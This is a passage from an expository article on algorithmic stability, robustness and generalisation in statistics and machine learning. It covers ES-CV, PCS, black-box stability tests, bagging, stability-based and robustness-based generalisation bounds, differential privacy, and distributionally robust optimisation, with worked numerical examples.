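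$$\mathrm{ES}(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big\lVert X\hat\beta_v(\tau) - \hat m(\tau)\big\rVert^2}{\big\lVert \hat m(\tau)\big\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator is the scatter of the fits around their average, and the denominator is the size of that average, so a low value means high stability. Suppose three fits predict 9, 10 and 11 for one case. Their mean squared scatter is 2/3, and dividing by 10² gives about 0.007. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 have the same scatter but a score of about 0.17, because the scatter is larger relative to the average.

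On very noisy data the measure may have no clear minimum, so Lim and Yu combine it with cross-validation. Their rule, ES-CV, picks the largest $\tau$ that minimises $\mathrm{ES}(\tau)$ without exceeding the cross-validation choice. Over 2,088 voxels, it cut the average number of predictors by about 60%, from 58.8 to 24.3. The average correlation between predicted and observed signals fell from 0.506 to 0.499, which Yu reports as a loss of 1.3%.

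ES-CV can never allow larger coefficients than cross-validation does, so part of this result was guaranteed. The small loss in prediction was not, and it shows that more than half of the original predictors had contributed very little, but not that the remaining 24 are the features that really drive each voxel. Yu has some support for that further claim from simulations, where the true features are known. In these, ES-CV selected far fewer false features than cross-validation did but missed somewhat more true ones. She considers such caution acceptable, and perhaps desirable, while scientists are over-claiming.

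### When the outlier-resistant method does worse

Yu describes a case in which a method built to withstand one kind of change does not withstand others.

Least squares chooses regression coefficients to minimise the sum of squared errors, and least absolute deviation (LAD) minimises the sum of their absolute values. With no predictors, least squares gives the mean and LAD gives the median, so statisticians often prefer LAD when they expect large errors. If the errors follow the double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, LAD is the maximum-likelihood method, and in large samples the median has half the variance of the mean. These are reasons to expect LAD to perform better than least squares when errors follow this distribution.

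El Karoui and colleagues, whose work Yu reports, found that it wins only while there are few predictors. When the number of predictors exceeds about 0.3 of the sample size, say 400 predictors for 1,000 observations, least squares has the smaller mean squared error. They trace this to a quantity of the form

$$\hat z = \varepsilon + r Z,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the original heavy-tailed error, $Z$ is an independent normal variable and $r$ is the size of the error in the estimated coefficients. With few predictors $r$ is small, so $\hat z$ looks double-exponential and LAD suits it. With many predictors the normal part dominates, and squared error suits it better.

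The proof assumes normally distributed predictors, but simulations with predictors from a real brain-imaging experiment gave the same pattern. In this setting, a loss function chosen to cope with heavy tails makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample. This result does not justify using least squares on data with typing errors, because double-exponential errors are only moderately heavy-tailed, and a single 800 typed in place of an 8 could ruin a least-squares fit.

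### Judgement calls and the PCS framework

The changes discussed so far affect the observations or their assumed distribution. Analysts also decide which records to discard, how to fill gaps and which model to fit, and an equally competent colleague might decide differently. Yu and Kumbier (2020) took account of such choices in a framework called PCS (predictability, computability and stability). *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) turns this framework into instructions for each stage of a project, from framing the question to communicating the results.

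Predictability is a "reality check" that requires an analysis to predict data the analyst held back, or at least agree with what experts already know. This check would usually exclude the rule that always answers 0.5. Computability covers the practical side of computing and the use of realistic simulations. Stability means that results hold under reasonable changes at every stage, including changes to the analyst's own decisions.

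Rewolinski and Yu illustrate the workflow with a study of children with head injuries. CT scans can find the dangerous injuries, but only about 5% of scans find any injury, and the radiation carries a cancer risk. Doctors would therefore like to identify children who can safely go without a scan. Staff at 25 emergency departments filled in a standard form for each child, and many forms have gaps. In some places the code 92 means that a question did not apply, such as one about the location of a wound the child doesn't have. A blank may mean that a busy doctor forgot to answer.

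Students in a graduate course at Berkeley cleaned these data with guidance from a clinician and made widely different decisions. Model performance varied about as much between the students' versions of the data as it did when the researchers resampled each version. A standard error calculated from one cleaned dataset reflects only the variation from resampling. If the two sources of variation were independent and equally large, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the reported one.

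Rewolinski and Yu therefore recommend keeping several cleaned versions of the data and repeating the later analysis on each, and PCS also uses such variation to build prediction intervals. But someone has to decide which changes are reasonable, and Auspurg disagreed with Ganslmeier and Vlandas over this. An analyst who allows enough changes can make almost any result look unstable. PCS narrows the choice by excluding analyses that predict badly and requiring analysts to document their reasons. This can't settle every dispute, because analyses that predict equally well may still support different conclusions, as they did for the voxels.

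### One formula for many kinds of change

PCS describes perturbations in words. In *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, Barber and Samworth (2026) put them into a single formula. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over pairs of datasets. Each draw from $P$ gives an original dataset $Z$ and a perturbed version $Z'$. The instability of an algorithm $A$ is the mean squared difference between its two outputs:

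$$\beta_P^2(A) = \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim P}\Big[\big(A(Z) - A(Z')\big)^2\Big].$$

The choice of $P$ determines the kind of stability. For deletion, $Z$ is fixed and $Z'$ is the same dataset with one case removed uniformly at random. For corruption, a dataset is drawn and some of its entries, chosen at random, are replaced with values from another distribution.

We can apply both versions to the numbers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Deleting them one at a time changes the mean by 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, so the average squared change is 0.25. For the median, it is 0.20. For the corruption version, we replace one randomly chosen number with 800.

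| Change to the data | $\beta_P^2$ for the mean | $\beta_P^2$ for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one number at random | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Replace one number at random with 800 | 25,281 | 0.60 |

Judged by deletion, there is little to choose between the two estimators. Judged by corruption, the mean is hopeless.

Freiesleben and Grote's definition covers every change in a domain, so it would give a different kind of answer. If the domain consists of all the ways to replace one of the five numbers with any value, the median moves by at most 1, so it is robust with a tolerance of 1. The mean can move by any amount, so it is not robust at any finite tolerance.

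An average can obscure how sensitive the mean is to the typing error. Suppose that the error happens in one dataset in a million and nothing else changes. The mean's $\beta_P^2$ then falls to about 0.025, a tenth of its value under deletion. That would reassure someone who runs millions of unimportant analyses, but not someone whose one analysis sets a drug dose. The average also requires a probability for each change, which may be unknown. A worst-case measure over a broad domain, however, can lead analysts to reject a method because of a failure that will never happen.

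Barber and Samworth note that $Z$ could include any input to the algorithm, such as a tuning parameter or a starting point for a search. In principle, it could therefore include many of the decisions that PCS covers. It is still an open question whether their theory gives useful guarantees for such inputs.

### Why tests cannot certify stability

If trust depends on stability, someone has to establish that a method is stable, and there are theorems against doing this by testing alone. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, compare a model $\hat f_n$ trained on $n$ cases with a model $\hat f_{n-1}$ trained on the same cases except the last. They call an algorithm $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if the predictions for a new case $X_{n+1}$ rarely differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

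$$\Pr\big(|\hat f_n(X_{n+1}) - \hat f_{n-1}(X_{n+1})| > \varepsilon\big) \le \delta.$$

Their result has three conditions. The tester may run the algorithm on any real or invented data but may not inspect how it works. The test must pass an unstable algorithm with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the algorithm and whatever the distribution of the data. Finally, the data take values in an uncountable set, such as the real numbers. If the tester has $N$ labelled cases, the test recognises a stable algorithm with probability at most

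$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $\delta^*$ is the algorithm's true probability of a change larger than $\varepsilon$.

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, if the tester has only the $n$ cases that the algorithm will train on, the test passes a perfectly stable algorithm ($\delta^* = 0$) at most 5.6% of the time. Ignoring the data and passing 5% of algorithms at random would do almost as well. With 20 times as many cases, the limit is still 41%.

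The proof alters a stable algorithm so that it behaves wildly whenever one particular number appears in the training data. Because there are uncountably many numbers, there is always one that the tester will almost certainly never try. The proof then alters the distribution so that this number occasionally appears. The altered algorithm is unstable, but the tester can hardly tell it from the original, so a test that rarely passes the altered algorithm must also rarely pass the original.

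Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, show that having finitely many possible values helps only if the tester can try nearly all of them. That is easy with yes-or-no labels, but not with the images that go with them. Computing power also limits the test. With the same $\alpha$ and $\delta$, a tester who has the computing power for only ten full training runs will pass a perfectly stable algorithm at most about 14% of the time, however much data there is.

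These theorems leave some ways to establish stability. Mathematicians have proved that some simple algorithms are stable, including ridge regression, which shrinks all its coefficients towards zero. If data are plentiful, a tester can also check stability at a much smaller sample size. Anyone can delete each case from their own dataset in turn and see whether the conclusion changes, but without further assumptions they can't certify that the algorithm would be just as stable on other datasets from the same source. Likewise, the stability checks in PCS can expose a fragile conclusion, but passing them doesn't rule out instability that wouldn't show up in the available data.

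### Making an algorithm stable by averaging

One can modify an algorithm to guarantee that it is stable, instead of testing whether it is. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) proves that bagging, a standard technique, provides this guarantee. In the version considered here, the user draws many random bags of $m$ cases from the $n$ available, without repeating a case within a bag, then trains the algorithm on each bag and averages the predictions.

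In this paper, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stability means that, for every dataset and every test case, at most a share $\delta$ of the training cases would each move the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ if someone deleted them. Write $p = m/n$ for the chance that a given case is in a bag. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, averaging over all possible bags gives this stability whenever

$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

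With 500 cases and bags of 250, the right-hand side is 1/1996. Setting $\delta = 0.1$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.071$, so at most 50 of the 500 cases can each change a given prediction by more than 0.071. Training on every possible bag is infeasible, and with 10,000 random bags the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon \approx 0.105$ with $\delta = 0.11$. The bound does not depend on the original algorithm, so the tester's problem of hidden flaws does not arise.

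Deleting a case has the same effect as averaging only over the bags that lack it, so a case matters only if predictions from bags with it differ from predictions from bags without it. Because the predictions lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 1/4, and each influential case accounts for part of that variance. This limits how many cases can have a large influence, though many can have a small one.

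This argument guarantees stability on average but not in the worst case. For example, an algorithm that memorises its training data might predict 1 for any case it was trained on and 0 for any other. If each bag contains half the data, the bagged prediction for a training case is 0.5. Deleting that case, one of 500, lowers the prediction to 0, a change of half the possible range. Soloff and colleagues show that no $\varepsilon$ below $p$ works in the worst case for every algorithm, so a strict worst-case guarantee requires very small bags, which usually reduce accuracy.

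In simulations, a logistic regression with 200 features and 500 cases was very unstable by itself but met the guarantee when bagged. With 1,000 cases, the regression was already stable, and bagging made little difference. Deep regression trees were also highly unstable until they were bagged.

Barber and Samworth extend the method to other perturbations. Bagging is suited to deletion because it trains on data with cases missing. To protect against corrupted values, one can add random noise to the data many times and average the results. If all values, including the corrupted ones, lie between −1 and 1 and one value in 500 is corrupted, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 keeps $\beta_P^2$ below about 0.027. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 lowers the bound to about 0.0009, but noise that large swamps data between −1 and 1 and may hide the signal along with the corruption.

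Averaging therefore only partly answers the objection from testing. It produces a new, stable algorithm but doesn't show whether the original was stable. The new algorithm may also be less useful. Barber and Samworth leave open how far its output differs from the original's. Statisticians have begun to work out how much accuracy must be given up for stability. Yu also points out that, in the brain-imaging problem, an average of many lasso fits can include every feature that any of them selected, so it no longer gives a short list to interpret.

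The bagging guarantee limits how much a prediction depends on individual training cases, even when the test case comes from a different distribution. It does not ensure that the prediction is right, so it does not guarantee robustness to distribution shift. If the developers bagged the pneumonia model, removing a typical training case would hardly change its output for a patient at the third hospital, but the model could still be wrong for one patient in five there.

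## Theorems that tie generalisation to stability and robustness

Learning theorists have proved that the stability of a training algorithm limits the model's generalisation gap on new cases from the hospital that supplied the training data. These theorems are the best argument for treating the properties as connected, because they show that one property implies another, not just that their definitions overlap. Nearly all of them assume that training cases and new cases come independently from the same distribution, so a stable algorithm can still produce a model that fails at a new hospital.

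### The gap as a change in loss

The simplest result is an identity. For each case $z_i$ in the training set $S$, let $z_i'$ be a spare case drawn from the same distribution, and let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$. The identity compares how the models trained on $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ perform on $z_i'$.

The model $A(S)$ has never met $z_i'$, so its expected loss on that case is simply its expected population risk. The training data of $A(S^{(i)})$ do include $z_i'$. Because the two cases come from the same distribution, swapping them changes no probabilities, and the expected loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$ equals the expected loss of $A(S)$ on $z_i$. Averaged over all $n$ positions, this is the expected empirical risk. Subtracting one from the other gives

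$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S)) - \hat{R}_S(A(S))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i')\big].$$

The expected generalisation gap equals the average amount by which a model's loss on a case rises when another case replaces it in the training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, prove this identity for algorithms that ignore the order of the data, and averaging over positions extends it to algorithms that depend on the order. The identity holds whatever the capacity of the model class or the shape of the distribution.

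We can check it on the three rules for estimating a probability of 0.7 from 20 outcomes, using squared loss to score each estimate as a forecast.

| Rule | Expected loss on a new outcome | Expected loss on the training data | Expected gap | Largest change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample mean | 0.2205 | 0.1995 | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| Last outcome | 0.42 | 0.399 | 0.021 | 1 |

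The sample mean and the last-outcome rule have the same generalisation gap, although replacing one outcome can change the last-outcome rule's prediction 20 times as much. For the sample mean, each of the 20 replacements raises the expected loss by 0.021. For the last-outcome rule, 19 replacements have no effect and the other raises the expected loss by 0.42, the probability that two independent outcomes differ. The average increase over the 20 replacements is therefore also 0.021.

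With squared loss, the expected gap is $2/n$ times the sum of the covariances between the estimate and each outcome. All weighted averages of the outcomes with weights that add up to 1 therefore have the same expected gap, whether they spread the weight evenly or put it all on one outcome.

A worst-case measure gives only an upper bound on the expected gap. If no replacement can change the loss on any case by more than $\beta$, the average change, and therefore the expected gap, is at most $\beta$. For the sample mean, $\beta$ is 0.0975, because moving a forecast from 0 to 0.05 when the outcome is 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.9025. For the last-outcome rule, $\beta$ is 1, although its expected gap is the same as the sample mean's.

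The average that matches the gap is also a weak kind of stability, because it includes only the loss on the swapped case and increases can cancel decreases. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of occurring, and a rule forecasts 1 if the 20 training outcomes contain an even number of ones and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single outcome reverses the forecast, so no rule could be less stable in the ordinary sense. But whether the number of ones is even carries no information about any single outcome, so on average the rule is wrong about half the training outcomes and half the new ones, and its expected gap is zero. A small gap therefore doesn't show that an algorithm's output is stable.

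*Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* (2015) proves that, with a suitable definition of stability, an algorithm is stable if and only if it generalises under all parametric loss functions at once. The paper uses this equivalence to show that adding artificial noise to the training examples can improve stability.

### From the average sample to the one in hand

The identity concerns an average over training sets, but a developer has only one. To get a bound that holds for nearly every training set, Bousquet and Elisseeff use uniform stability, a worst-case condition which requires that, for every dataset and every test case, removing one training example changes the loss by at most a fixed amount. Replacing an example then changes the loss by at most twice that amount. Below, $\beta$ denotes the bound for replacement.

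Their argument treats the gap itself as a function of the data. Replacing one example changes the population risk by at most $\beta$. It changes the empirical risk by at most $\beta + M/n$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss, since one term of that average belongs to a different example. A quantity that depends on many independent draws, and only slightly on each, rarely strays far from its mean. McDiarmid's inequality makes this precise, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

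$$\beta + (2n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Stability keeps the average gap small and keeps the gap in any one sample close to that average. The bound goes to zero as the data grow only if $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm "stable" only if its $\beta$ shrinks like $1/n$.

The bound can be very loose. For the sample mean of 10,000 outcomes, with $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 0.061, but the gap exceeds about 0.003 in only 5% of samples. With 20 outcomes the bound is 1.44, which is useless because the squared loss of a forecast never exceeds 1.

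Bousquet and Elisseeff also have a result that needs only the average size of the change in loss on a training example when another example replaces it. If that average is $1/n$, with $n = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1$, the gap is at most 0.084 with 95% confidence. The worst-case assumption gives a tighter bound here, 0.037 if $\beta = 1/n$ holds uniformly. The difference is much greater at 99.9% confidence, where the average-case bound rises to 0.59 and the uniform one only to 0.056.

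Both approaches can work where bounds based on capacity fail. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each new case the majority label of the few training cases closest to it. The class of functions it could produce has unlimited capacity, so a capacity bound would be infinite. But deleting a training case affects only nearby predictions, and Rogers and Wagner used this in 1978 to show that the classifier's estimated error is close to its true error.

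Many popular methods are uniformly stable because they penalise large parameters. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, give a short proof for convex losses. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the parameters that minimise the penalised training loss on two datasets that differ in one example. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance $r$ changes the penalised loss on any case by at most $Lr$. As the datasets share all their other examples, $h'$ can be worse than $h$ on the first dataset by at most $2L\lVert h-h'\rVert/n$. But a penalty of strength $\lambda$ makes the objective curve upwards, and moving from $h$ to $h'$ costs at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$. Both can hold only if $h$ and $h'$ are at most $4L/(\lambda n)$ apart, so

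$$\beta \le \frac{4L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $M = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and 10,000 examples, $\beta$ is 0.0004 and the 95% bound on the gap is 0.11. Making the penalty ten times weaker raises the bound to almost 1. But a strong penalty may prevent the model from fitting the data.

Kutin and Niyogi (2002) object that uniform stability is too restrictive, because several natural algorithms violate it. The problem is most obvious for classifiers whose loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The loss on a case can change only by 0 or 1, so any $\beta$ below 1 means it never changes. We could turn any dataset into any other by replacing the examples one at a time, so such an algorithm would have to return the same classifier whatever the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by applying their theory to the continuous score that a classifier computes before rounding it to a label.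 Kutin and Niyogi instead require only that changing one training example usually makes little difference to the error on the training examples, and they prove that this is enough to keep the gap small.

### Stability and what can be learned

A small generalisation gap does not imply a small error, so theorists also asked how stability relates to successful learning. They call a class of prediction rules learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the best rule in the class, at a rate that holds for every distribution. An obvious candidate is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the lowest training loss.

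Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, proved that a form of stability is sufficient for generalisation, and both necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to approach the best rule in the class. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, state the stability condition for binary classification. An algorithm is stable if deleting one training example and retraining changes the loss on that example by an amount that becomes negligible as the data grow, with probability approaching 1, uniformly over distributions. A class is learnable exactly when empirical risk minimisation on it is stable in this sense.

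For example, suppose we diagnose an infection whenever a patient's temperature exceeds a cut-off, and that some cut-off would classify everyone correctly. The algorithm puts its cut-off halfway between the warmest healthy patient and the coolest infected one in the data. Deleting anyone else leaves the cut-off where it was, so at most two of the $n$ deletions can change a diagnosis. Now suppose the algorithm can choose any possible rule, and that it memorises the training patients and classifies every other temperature as healthy. Deleting any infected patient changes that patient's diagnosis from right to wrong. This algorithm is unstable, and the class of all rules is not learnable.

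This equivalence is less informative than it looks. In classification, a class of rules is learnable exactly when its capacity is finite, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs its rules can label in every possible way. Finite capacity in turn ensures uniform convergence, meaning that training loss and population risk are close for all rules in the class at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the proof that stability is necessary relies on this chain of implications. Stability therefore characterised learnability only where uniform convergence already did.

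They then constructed a problem that can be learned without uniform convergence. The task is to find the centre of a distribution from observations that each reveal a random half of the coordinates. With 10 observations in 1,024 dimensions, there is a 63% chance that at least one coordinate is never visible. In infinitely many dimensions this is almost certain, however many observations there are. An algorithm that only minimises training loss can put its guess far from the centre along an invisible coordinate without increasing its training loss. In their example, such a guess has a training loss of 0 and a population risk of 1/2, although the best possible risk is 0. Training loss therefore doesn't converge uniformly to population risk, and empirical risk minimisation fails. But adding a penalty on large parameters, and weakening it at a suitable rate as the data grow, solves the problem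 because the penalty makes the algorithm stable.

Their general theorem states that any learning problem with a bounded loss is learnable if and only if some algorithm is stable and has a training loss that approaches the minimum as the amount of data grows. Their definitions of stability average over the choice of replaced example, and all three of our rules meet them. Only the sample mean also meets the second condition, because the training loss of the constant rule stays at 0.25 and that of the last-outcome rule tends towards 0.42, while the minimum tends towards 0.21. This is the most precise answer to the puzzle of how a rule can be stable but useless. Stability keeps the training loss close to the loss on new data, but both can still be high if the rule fits the data poorly.

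The theorem guarantees only that some suitable algorithm exists. An algorithm that works well on one distribution may be neither stable nor a minimiser of training loss. Learnability is also a strong requirement. Xu and Mannor (2010) remark in *Robustness and Generalization* that the class of all measurable functions is not learnable, because no algorithm can achieve a single rate that holds for every distribution.

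### Robustness to small differences between cases

Xu and Mannor look for a guarantee that comes from how a fitted model treats similar cases. Divide the space of all possible cases, meaning inputs together with their labels, into $K$ cells, and fix the cells before seeing the data. An algorithm is $(K, \varepsilon)$-robust if, whenever a training case $s$ and any other case $z$ lie in the same cell,

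$$|\ell(A(S), s) - \ell(A(S), z)| \le \varepsilon.$$

In general, $\varepsilon$ may depend on the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the absolute value of the gap is then at most

$$\varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a clinic sorts its patients into 50 groups by age and symptoms. For each patient, it predicts the diagnosis, ill or well, that is more common among training patients in the same group. Fifty groups and two diagnoses make 100 cells. Everyone in a cell has the same prediction and the same true label, and therefore the same loss, so $\varepsilon = 0$. With 10,000 training patients, a maximum loss of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.12. If the algorithm's loss varied within cells, the bound would be about $0.12 + \varepsilon$.

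The $\varepsilon$ term comes from robustness, which keeps the loss on new cases within $\varepsilon$ of the loss on training cases in the same cell. The square-root term covers the difference between each cell's share of the training data and its true probability, added up over the cells. This difference does not depend on the algorithm, and it is small because the training cases are a random sample from the same distribution as the new cases.

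Robustness here means that the model does about as well on new cases as on training cases that resemble them. It does not include robustness to distribution shift. When the pneumonia model moves to a hospital with another scanner, many scans may fall in cells that held few or no training images, and the square-root term no longer accounts for the difference. Xu and Mannor conjecture that a similar bound would hold for slightly mismatched data, with an extra term for the size of the mismatch, but leave this to future work.

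Xu and Mannor note that their robustness also differs from stability. Stability compares models from two training sets, while their robustness compares two cases under one model. For the three rules, the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, so two cells are enough, and any two cases in the same cell are identical. All three rules, including the unstable last-outcome rule, are therefore perfectly robust, with $K = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

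The bound's main weakness is that it grows with $K$, the number of cells. If a model uses two measurements and we divide each into 10 intervals, there are 200 cells, counting both labels, and the bound for 10,000 cases is about 0.17. With six measurements, there are two million cells and the bound is about 17, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Coarser cells reduce $K$ but usually increase $\varepsilon$.

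### Whether weak robustness explains generalisation

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation, and conclude that robustness is a fundamental property of successful learning. If that were right in a substantial sense, it would come close to unifying robustness and generalisation.

An algorithm is weakly robust if, for each training set size $n$, we can choose a set of possible test samples of $n$ cases that meets two conditions as $n$ grows. The probability that a test sample falls in the set must approach 1, and the average test loss on the worst sample in the set must exceed the training loss by an amount that shrinks to zero. An algorithm generalises here if the expected loss on a new case exceeds the training loss by an amount that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

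Generalisation and weak robustness are nearly the same condition. By the law of large numbers, the average loss on a large fresh sample is almost always close to the expected loss on a new case. If the expected loss is close to the training loss, then so is the average loss on nearly every fresh sample, and the converse holds because the loss is bounded. The proof uses no cells and no notion of similarity between cases. To show that an algorithm that generalises is weakly robust, it uses as the required set all samples on which the test loss doesn't exceed the training loss by much. That set always exists for an algorithm that generalises, but we can identify it only if we already know how the model performs on new data.

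Weak robustness mostly restates generalisation, so it gives a developer nothing new to check. The original $(K, \varepsilon)$ condition is stricter and isn't necessary for generalisation. But it explains more, because one can sometimes establish it from the form of the model, for instance from a limit on how fast the loss changes with the input.

### Counting only the cells that contain data

Xu and Mannor suspected that the dependence on $K$ could be reduced, but this proved difficult. A 2017 paper claimed to improve the underlying probability inequality. In 2020, Qian and colleagues refuted this claim and showed that the factor $\sqrt{K}$ is unavoidable for the worst distribution. The 2017 team acknowledged the refutation.

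Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, get around this by using the training data to find out whether the distribution is that bad. Let $T$ be the number of cells that contain at least one training case, and $\zeta$ the largest loss of the fitted model on any case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

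$$\varepsilon + \zeta\left((\sqrt{2}+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

In the new bound, the total number of cells appears only inside a logarithm. Suppose there are a million cells but the 10,000 training cases occupy just 10 of them. With $\zeta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the new bound is $0.35 + \varepsilon$, while the old one is about $11.8 + \varepsilon$. If there are only 100 cells and all are occupied, the new bound is worse, at $0.86 + \varepsilon$ against $0.12 + \varepsilon$, because its constants are larger.

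The bound therefore depends on how concentrated the data are. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the cells, ranked from most to least common, fall off exponentially, $T$ grows only like a power of $\ln n$ and does not depend on $K$. They also report that $T$ was far smaller than $K$ in various real datasets. The improvement makes the theorem useful for more problems, but the theorem still connects a model's consistency on similar cases to its generalisation gap on the training distribution.

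### Privacy and replicability

Differential privacy was developed to protect personal data, but it is also a stability condition, so private algorithms generalise without being designed to. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if replacing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. In the strictest version, the probability of every set of outputs may change by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$. The expected loss on any case can then also change by at most that factor, so with losses between 0 and 1 the identity limits the expected gap to $e^{\eta}-1$, which is about 0.105 for $\eta = 0.1$.

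A related requirement is replicability. A randomised algorithm is replicable if, with high probability, it gives exactly the same output when run twice with the same random numbers on independent samples from the same distribution. In *Stability Is Stable* (2023), Bun and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of statistical problems, one can convert a private algorithm into a replicable one, and vice versa, using moderately more data. The equivalence does not extend to computing time, because for some problems that are easy to solve privately, an efficient replicable algorithm would break public-key cryptography.

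Two further papers from 2023, *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins and colleagues) and *From Robustness to Differential Privacy and Back* (Asi and colleagues), gave general methods for turning an estimator that withstands corrupted data into a private one. Asi and colleagues also found that, for estimates of a few quantities, the best achievable error under privacy level $\eta$ is essentially the best achievable error when someone may corrupt about $1/\eta$ records in the sample (10 records for $\eta = 0.1$). As with the median, this robustness is a property of the estimator, not of a fitted model.

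### Stability as a bounded response to a disturbance

Control engineers have long called a system "robust" if it keeps disturbances from growing. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (Fabiani, 2026) applies this idea to training, which usually consists of many small updates to a model's parameters.

Two runs of the same training procedure can start from the same point but use datasets that differ in one example. At each step, the procedure carries forward any existing difference between the two sets of parameters, perhaps shrinking or enlarging it, and the differing example adds a little more. Fabiani treats the added part as an external disturbance and the final difference in loss as the system's response. Uniform stability then means that the response to any such disturbance is bounded.

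In the simplest case, each step shrinks the existing difference by 10% and the differing example adds at most 0.0001. The difference then never exceeds 0.001, however long training lasts, because at that size each step removes as much as the example can add. Without this shrinking, the difference could reach 1 after 10,000 steps. The final sensitivity therefore depends on how much one example can add, which in several common settings is proportional to $1/n$, and on how far the procedure amplifies it. Fabiani derives a condition that bounds the amplification and can be searched for by computer.

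The method recovers known results for gradient descent, which moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It also applies to faster variants that carry over momentum from earlier steps, for which the difference need not shrink at every step. Fabiani's experiments indicate that fast convergence doesn't guarantee insensitivity to the data, so an engineer who wants stability can't choose a training method on speed alone.

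This unifies the terms more literally than anything so far, because it treats stability as a kind of robustness and derives generalisation from it. But the only disturbance it covers is the replacement of a training example, so it gives no guarantee when the scanner or the patients change.

### What remains unexplained about deep networks

Large neural networks often generalise well, and the theorems do not yet explain why. Uniform stability is particularly hard to use as an explanation because a deep network can fit pure noise, as Grote and colleagues note. Suppose that a training procedure fits any labels perfectly and is trained on images labelled by tossing a fair coin. If the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label, the training loss is 0 and the expected loss on new images labelled the same way is 0.5. By the identity, the average change in loss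 under replacement is 0.5, so $\beta$ is at least 0.5.

But uniform stability must hold for every possible dataset, so the same $\beta$ of at least 0.5 applies when the procedure trains on real photographs with correct labels. The gap may be tiny there, but any bound based on $\beta$ is useless. Fabiani's certificate has the same problem because it too must hold for every dataset. A procedure that stops early or has a strong enough penalty may avoid the problem, but only by losing the ability to memorise arbitrary labels.

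The cell-based bounds are weak when the number of cells is large. Xu and Mannor show that a network's robustness depends on the size of its weights and its number of layers, but not on the number of units per layer. The dependence on depth is exponential. In a network with 10 layers, where the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to at most 2, a change in the input can grow by a factor of up to about 1,000. To keep $\varepsilon$ near 0.1, the cells must then be about 0.0001 wide in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For small images of 28 by 28 pixels, the number of cells has more than 3,000 digits. Counting only occupied cells does not help if nearly every training image has a cell to itself, because $T$ is then about as large as $n$ and the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues exceeds the maximum loss.

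The identity still holds for any network, whatever its size. But if the network fits its training data perfectly, the gap is its error on new data, and the identity equates that error with the average increase in loss on an image when another image replaces it in the training set. A network that does well on new photographs must therefore be stable in this narrow sense. To explain its success, one would have to show, without first measuring its error, why training on correctly labelled photographs produces this stability when training on random labels does not.

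## Sampling error and changed conditions treated as one problem

The stability theorems apply only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation drop that restriction by treating sampling error and distribution shift as one problem, since in both the distribution we have differs from the one we care about. One hundred test patients differ by chance from the home hospital's population, and that population differs from the third hospital's because the scanner or the patients are different. On this view, a model generalises and is robust if it does well on every distribution near the observed one.

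The method has three steps. Choose a reference distribution, usually the observed data, choose a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions around it, and train the model whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[\ell(f,z)].$$

If the distribution met in use belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, the expected loss under it can't exceed the worst case over $\mathcal{U}$, whatever caused the difference. The four slots could not yield this kind of implication.

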